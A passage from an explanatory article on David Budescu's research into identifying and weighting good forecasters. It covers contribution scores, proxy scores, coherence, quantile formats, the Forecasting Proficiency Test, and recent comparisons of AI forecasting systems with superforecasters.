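Contribution weights came first in all eight groups, which is strong evidence for the method. But they added least, about half a point, for the 2013–14 teams, whose plain average was already very accurate. Teammates share what they know, so presumably fewer people have information that the rest of the crowd lacks.

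The results also weaken one claim from the first study. On the Forecasting ACE data, weighting people by their past accuracy was worse than not weighting them at all. Here, accuracy weighting beat the plain average in seven of the eight groups. A forecaster's record is therefore useful, though contribution scores are a better way to use it.

Chen and colleagues also found that the method did well when they added hypothetical malevolent forecasters to the crowd. A forecaster who is always wrong on purpose soon has a negative contribution and gets a weight of zero. One who forecast honestly for a year and then lied on the one question that mattered would be much harder to stop.

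### The need for a track record

Contribution weights can't be used on the first day of a tournament, when nobody has a record. On the Forecasting ACE site, the ten-event minimum excluded two-thirds of the volunteers. Budescu and Chen suggested giving newcomers a standard starting weight, such as an equal share, and relying more on their contributions as their records grow.

The record doesn't have to be long. In one test, Chen and colleagues had the trained individuals of 2013–14 answer 25 practice questions and then kept only the top 20 contributors. This cut the number of forecasts the organizers had to collect by 57%, and the smaller crowd scored 95.3 on 36 later questions. However, the practice questions have to resolve first, which can take months.

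The 2014 paper appeared in print in 2015 and won the 2016 Exeter Prize for the previous year's best article in experimental economics, behavioral economics or decision theory. The prize citation, in the University of Exeter Business School's *Exeter Prize*, calls the method a middle ground between relying on a crowd and relying on experts. It suggests that future versions might consider whether experts have an incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

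This could be a problem if organizers paid people by contribution. If a tenth person who believes the chance is 0.7 joins the crowd of nine who say 0.2, an honest forecast moves the average only to 0.25. A forecast of 1 moves it to 0.28, closer to what the tenth person believes, and so has a higher expected contribution. The 2011 volunteers did not have this reason to exaggerate, because the leaderboard rewarded participation and individual accuracy.

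### People and machines

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017. Three research groups competed to find the best ways to combine human judgment with statistical models. Budescu and Mark Himmelstein belonged to one of the groups, Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events (SAGE).

IARPA assigned volunteers to the groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. Each season lasted only six to eight months, which left little time to identify the best forecasters from their track records. In the first season SAGE received 1,939 volunteers, but only 559 made any forecasts and 326 made five or more. This shortage of data led Budescu and Himmelstein to look for signs of skill available sooner.

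A hybrid system also depends on whether people will use an algorithm's forecasts. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

Both projects belong to a period when machines mostly assisted human forecasters. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On this benchmark, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the forecasters had worked largely alone, and that the AI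 systems might be copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. But the superforecasters saw the prices too and didn't clearly beat them either, so this doesn't count against parity. Teams of superforecasters who updated their forecasts might well do better than the 2024 group, though AI systems have also improved since July. FRI planned a new human round for fall 2026. Weighting also seems to help crowds of machines. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 language models that had no web access, and found that weights learned from past questions beat both simple averages and every single model, though the models remained less accurate than the prediction market.

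## Measuring who forecasts well

Past accuracy is the best guide to a forecaster's future accuracy, but nobody can calculate it until events resolve. The Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023). Budescu looked for faster ways to identify good forecasters with Mark Himmelstein, who was also in Fordham's psychology department.

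### Traits and track records

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used data from both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The first season had 188 questions, and they analyzed the 326 most active volunteers. The second had 398 questions and 547 paid forecasters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for hiring people to do small tasks.

Before forecasting, the first-season volunteers spent about 50 minutes on tests. Four measured intelligence, mainly reasoning with numbers and patterns. Two questionnaires covered thinking style, including willingness to argue against one's own beliefs. The volunteers also took a true-or-false quiz on world politics and said how confident they were in each answer, which gave a measure of overconfidence.

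Together with age, gender and education, these traits explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second, which used a shorter set of tests. Intelligence accounted for 21% of the explained part in the first season and 56% in the second, according to dominance analysis, Budescu's 1993 method. Education's share fell from 44% to almost nothing, probably because only 11% of the Mechanical Turk workers had a bachelor's degree.

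Overconfidence on the quiz was a weak predictor, with a share of 7% in the first season and 3% in the second. Political knowledge was no better a predictor, but the second-season quiz had a reliability of zero, so this is hardly evidence that knowledge doesn't help.

The researchers then added each person's record to the model as questions resolved. Forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches, so people who forecast late look better than they are. The table compares three measures of past accuracy. For each measure, it shows how much of the difference between forecasters on later questions was explained by the full model, which also included their traits and how active they were.

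| Measure of past accuracy | Season 1, after 80 questions | Season 2, after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty | 34% | 41% |
| The same, also adjusted for timing | 41% | 48% |
| Item response model | 57% | 53% |

Item response theory is the branch of test theory that gives each question its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong test takers from weak ones. Budescu had already applied it to forecasters in *An IRT forecasting model* (2017), written with Bo, Lewis, Tetlock and Mellers. In the 2021 version, a person's expected accuracy on a question is

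*b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)*e*⁻ᵏᵗ + *λθ*

where *t* is the time left until the question resolves. An average forecaster's accuracy is *b*₀ long before that date and *b*₁ at the end, and *k* sets how quickly it changes. The person's skill is *θ*, and *λ* is how much skill matters on that question. A good forecast therefore counts for more on a question with a high *λ*.

After only 20 questions had resolved, volunteers' past performance predicted their accuracy better than their traits did. At first, though, the useful predictor was how many forecasts they had made rather than how accurate those were, partly because the most active volunteers kept revising their forecasts.

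A stricter test gave more modest results. Himmelstein and colleagues estimated the volunteers' skill from the first 60 questions and compared it with their accuracy on the last 64. The item response scores correlated with later accuracy at .41, and predictions from traits alone at .22, so they accounted for about 17% and 5% of the variation in later accuracy. Some of the remaining variation is luck, which no method could predict.

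Better measurement of individuals also did little to improve the crowd's forecasts. In the first season, the unweighted average had a Brier score of 0.271, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. Weighting people by traits alone lowered the score to 0.239, and the best combination of traits and past accuracy lowered it to 0.236. Past accuracy added more in the second season. Still, a few short reasoning tests seem a good way to weight forecasters on the first day of a tournament, provided that earlier data show how to combine the tests.

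### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

A proxy score compares a forecast with the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome, so it can be calculated as soon as everyone has answered. One version takes the Brier score a forecaster would get under each possible outcome and averages these scores, weighting each by the probability the crowd gives that outcome.

Suppose the crowd gives an event a probability of 0.25 and one forecaster says 0.15. The forecaster's squared error will be 0.7225 if the event happens and 0.0225 if it doesn't. The proxy score is 0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975. For any forecast *f* and crowd forecast *c* on a yes-or-no question, the formula simplifies to

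(*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The second term is the same for everyone, so the best score on a question always goes to whoever is closest to the crowd.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, tested such scores in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events at the same times, so nobody could do well by choosing easy questions or waiting. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a talk by the same three researchers, almost certainly describes the same experiment. It had 406 participants, 175 of whom completed all five rounds. They answered 12 questions about the economy, politics and COVID-19, including who would win the 2020 US presidential election. The slides date the rounds to August to October 2021, but the year must have been 2020, since most of the questions resolved in November 2020.

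Among the 175 forecasters, average proxy scores and average Brier scores correlated at .66. The researchers also split 11 of the questions into a group of five and a group of six, in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on the questions in one group predicted accuracy on the other group almost as well as real accuracy scores did.

The researchers then ranked people by their proxy scores so far and used the top-ranked ones to forecast the next round. The single best-ranked forecaster was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person came first every time, which could have been luck, so they also drew small groups at random from the top 50. These groups still did better than groups drawn from everyone.

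Proxy scores helped by screening out people who make large errors. This made it possible to get accuracy similar to a big crowd's from far fewer people. The scores did not make the big crowd more accurate, because most of those errors already cancel out in a crowd that size.

In some conditions, a crowd's average forecast may be a better standard for judging forecasters than the outcome. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.3 gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 0.7. The average forecast of a good crowd is less subject to this kind of luck. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* demonstrates the effect in a simulation. It also reports a study of 894 people in which scores against the crowd measured ability more efficiently than scores against outcomes.

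Proxy scores would encourage conformity if forecasters competed for them. Someone who believes the chance is 0.6 but expects the crowd to say 0.3 would score best by reporting 0.3. If everyone did this, the crowd's forecast would lose the independent opinions that make it accurate. Participants in the experiment had no such incentive because their bonuses depended on real accuracy.

Himmelstein and colleagues suggest asking people for their own forecast and, separately, for what they expect others to forecast, then scoring the second answer against the crowd's forecasts. This gives people a reason to answer both questions honestly. But the second answer indicates forecasting skill only if the crowd is fairly accurate.

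Even with honest forecasters, a proxy score penalizes anyone who is right when the crowd is wrong. In Budescu and Chen's example, nine forecasters give 0.2 and one gives 0.7. The lone forecaster has the highest contribution score but would get the worst proxy score, because 0.7 is 0.45 from the crowd's average of 0.25, while 0.2 is only 0.05 from it. Proxy scores are therefore best for removing careless or confused forecasters early on. They are poor at finding the few people who know something the others don't, so organizers would need to switch to contribution scores once enough questions have resolved.

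### Coherence

Coherence, the internal consistency that Wallsten and Budescu wrote about in 1983, is another possible sign of skill that doesn't depend on outcomes. For example, someone might give a 30% chance that inflation will be below 2%, a 40% chance that it will be from 2% to 4%, and a 60% chance that it will be 4% or less. The first two answers add up to 70% rather than 60%, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

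Emily Ho wrote her 2020 doctoral dissertation at Fordham on using coherence to combine judgments. In 2024, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein published a paper on whether coherent people forecast better. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* included their coherence task in a set of tests that produced 20 scores per person. In a pilot with 170 people, the coherence task wasn't among the tests that gave the most information per minute about general ability, possibly because it takes longer.

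A forecaster can disagree with everyone and still score well on coherence, which is an advantage over proxy scores. But coherent forecasts can be inaccurate, as when someone in a desert says every day that there is a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain. Coherence probably also overlaps with numerical ability, so its usefulness depends on how much it adds to an ordinary numeracy test.

### Quantiles or bins

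The format of a question also affects how well the answers separate good forecasters from bad ones. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov, Budescu and two others, compares two ways of forecasting a quantity. Their 2024 conference poster lists Budescu's affiliations as Fordham and FRI.

One question was how many Russian rubles a US dollar would be worth at the close on 31 May 2024. People fill in values for fixed percentages in the quantile format, and percentages for fixed ranges of values (bins) in the probability format. The answers below are invented and express roughly the same opinion in each format.

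| Quantile format: chance that the rate will be this or less | Answer (rubles) | Probability format: range | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | Less than 80 | 3% |
| 25% | 87 | 80 to under 85 | 14% |
| 50% | 90 | 85 to under 90 | 33% |
| 75% | 93 | 90 to under 95 | 33% |
| 95% | 98 | 95 or more | 17% |

The researchers scored the quantile answers with the S-score, which penalizes each value based on its distance from the outcome. In the usual version, the penalty for a 5% value is 0.05 points for each ruble the outcome is above it and 0.95 points for each ruble the outcome is below it. If the 5% value is 82, the penalty is 0.5 points for an outcome of 92 and 1.9 points for an outcome of 80. The researchers scored the probability answers with a Brier score that gives some credit for probability assigned to bins close to the right one.

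The study had 1,147 participants, recruited online, and five forecasting surveys. In the first and fifth surveys, each person answered the same two forms, one in each format, with the formats swapped in the fifth. Each person's two quantile scores therefore came from different questions, so comparing them is a fairly demanding test of whether the score measures something lasting. The surveys in between used the other three forms.

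The total number of questions is unclear. The poster describes five forms of six questions each, or 30, but the abstract of the full paper, also called *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gives 36. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* also gives 36, for a slightly larger sample that appears to come from the same project.

| | Quantile format | Probability format |
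|---|---|---|
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | .58 | .26 |
| Variation in first- and fifth-survey accuracy explained by the surveys between | 66% | 17% |
| Internal consistency of a six-question form | .54 to .76 | .06 to .56 |

Internal consistency here means Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the questions on a form identify the same people as better forecasters. The quantile format had a higher alpha on every form, though the gap on one form was only .54 to .45 in the first survey.

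The standard formula in test theory for how reliability grows with test length implies that raising a correlation from .26 to .58 takes about four times as many questions. So an organizer would need around 24 questions with bins to rank people as reliably as six quantile questions do.

A simulation helps explain the difference. When the outcome is close to what people expected, scores in the probability format cluster at the good end of the scale. When the outcome is a surprise, only a poor forecaster who assigned a high probability to an unlikely bin can get a perfect score. The bins presumably also hint at the answer. Someone with no idea what a ruble is worth can see from them that the answer is probably around 80 to 95, whereas the quantile format lets them answer 5 or 500.

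People made more errors in the quantile format. Some entered their values in descending order, even though the 95th percentile can't be lower than the 5th. Others entered values that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve.

These errors could account for some of the format's advantage. If the same people misread the question in every survey, their scores will be consistently bad. That consistency raises reliability, but it reflects how well people understand the format, not how well they forecast. This may not matter much for screening out weak forecasters, but it matters for finding the best ones. Repeating the analysis without the impossible answers would show how much of the advantage remains. Zhu and colleagues recommend the quantile format, especially for finding talent, but say its instructions and interface need work.

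### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an FRI project led by Himmelstein, combines quantile questions with cognitive tasks in a one-hour test of forecasting ability. Budescu did not co-author the November 2024 version, but the project's test battery included the coherence task he developed with Ho and Himmelstein.

One of the more informative cognitive tasks measures denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a bigger chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. Others test whether people revise probabilities correctly when they get new evidence. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predicted forecasting accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

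The forecasting questions involve quantities in different units, such as dollars and percentages. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, make them comparable by dividing each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. In their item response model, a person's errors have a typical size of

*σ* / *e*ᵃᶿ

where *σ* is the question's difficulty, *θ* is the person's skill and *a* is how much skill matters on the question. If *a* is 0.5, moving up one unit of skill cuts the typical error by about 40%.

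Scores on a later version of the test explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a very strong correlation of about .87. The 75% refers to differences between people, not to how often high scorers are right or what share of events is predictable.

The figure also depends on who takes the test. Suppose the variance in accuracy that the test predicts is only a third as large among applicants for a forecasting job as in the general sample (25 instead of 75), while the unpredicted variance is still 25. The test would then explain 25 / (25 + 25) = 50% of the variance in accuracy among applicants.

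The kind of question matters too. All the questions in the project's data were about quantities with a past record to extrapolate from. Accurately forecasting a coup or events decades away may depend on other skills.

Reaching that figure presumably takes weeks rather than an hour of testing, because the later version of the test includes forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks. In an earlier version, the forecasting questions took a month or more to resolve, according to a post on Telling the Future by a former Good Judgment Project forecaster, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. That version explained over 60% of the variance, and its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* found a correlation of about .67 between cognitive scores and accuracy, which is a similar share of the variance (45%).

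The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. However, only two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. The earlier version was better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best. The test is probably most useful for deciding whom to invite to a tournament, but finding the very best forecasters still requires the tournament.

Reliable scores also make it easier to tell whether training works, because random error hides small improvements. With reliabilities of .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins, a trial using bins would need more than twice as many participants to detect the same gain in skill.

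Budescu has since co-authored *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors also include Himmelstein and Atanasov. The researchers asked people to predict how much different training modules would improve forecasting accuracy, with a chance of payment for good predictions. Collecting predictions in advance makes it harder to call a result obvious afterward. The survey was due to close on 31 December 2025, and its page has no results.
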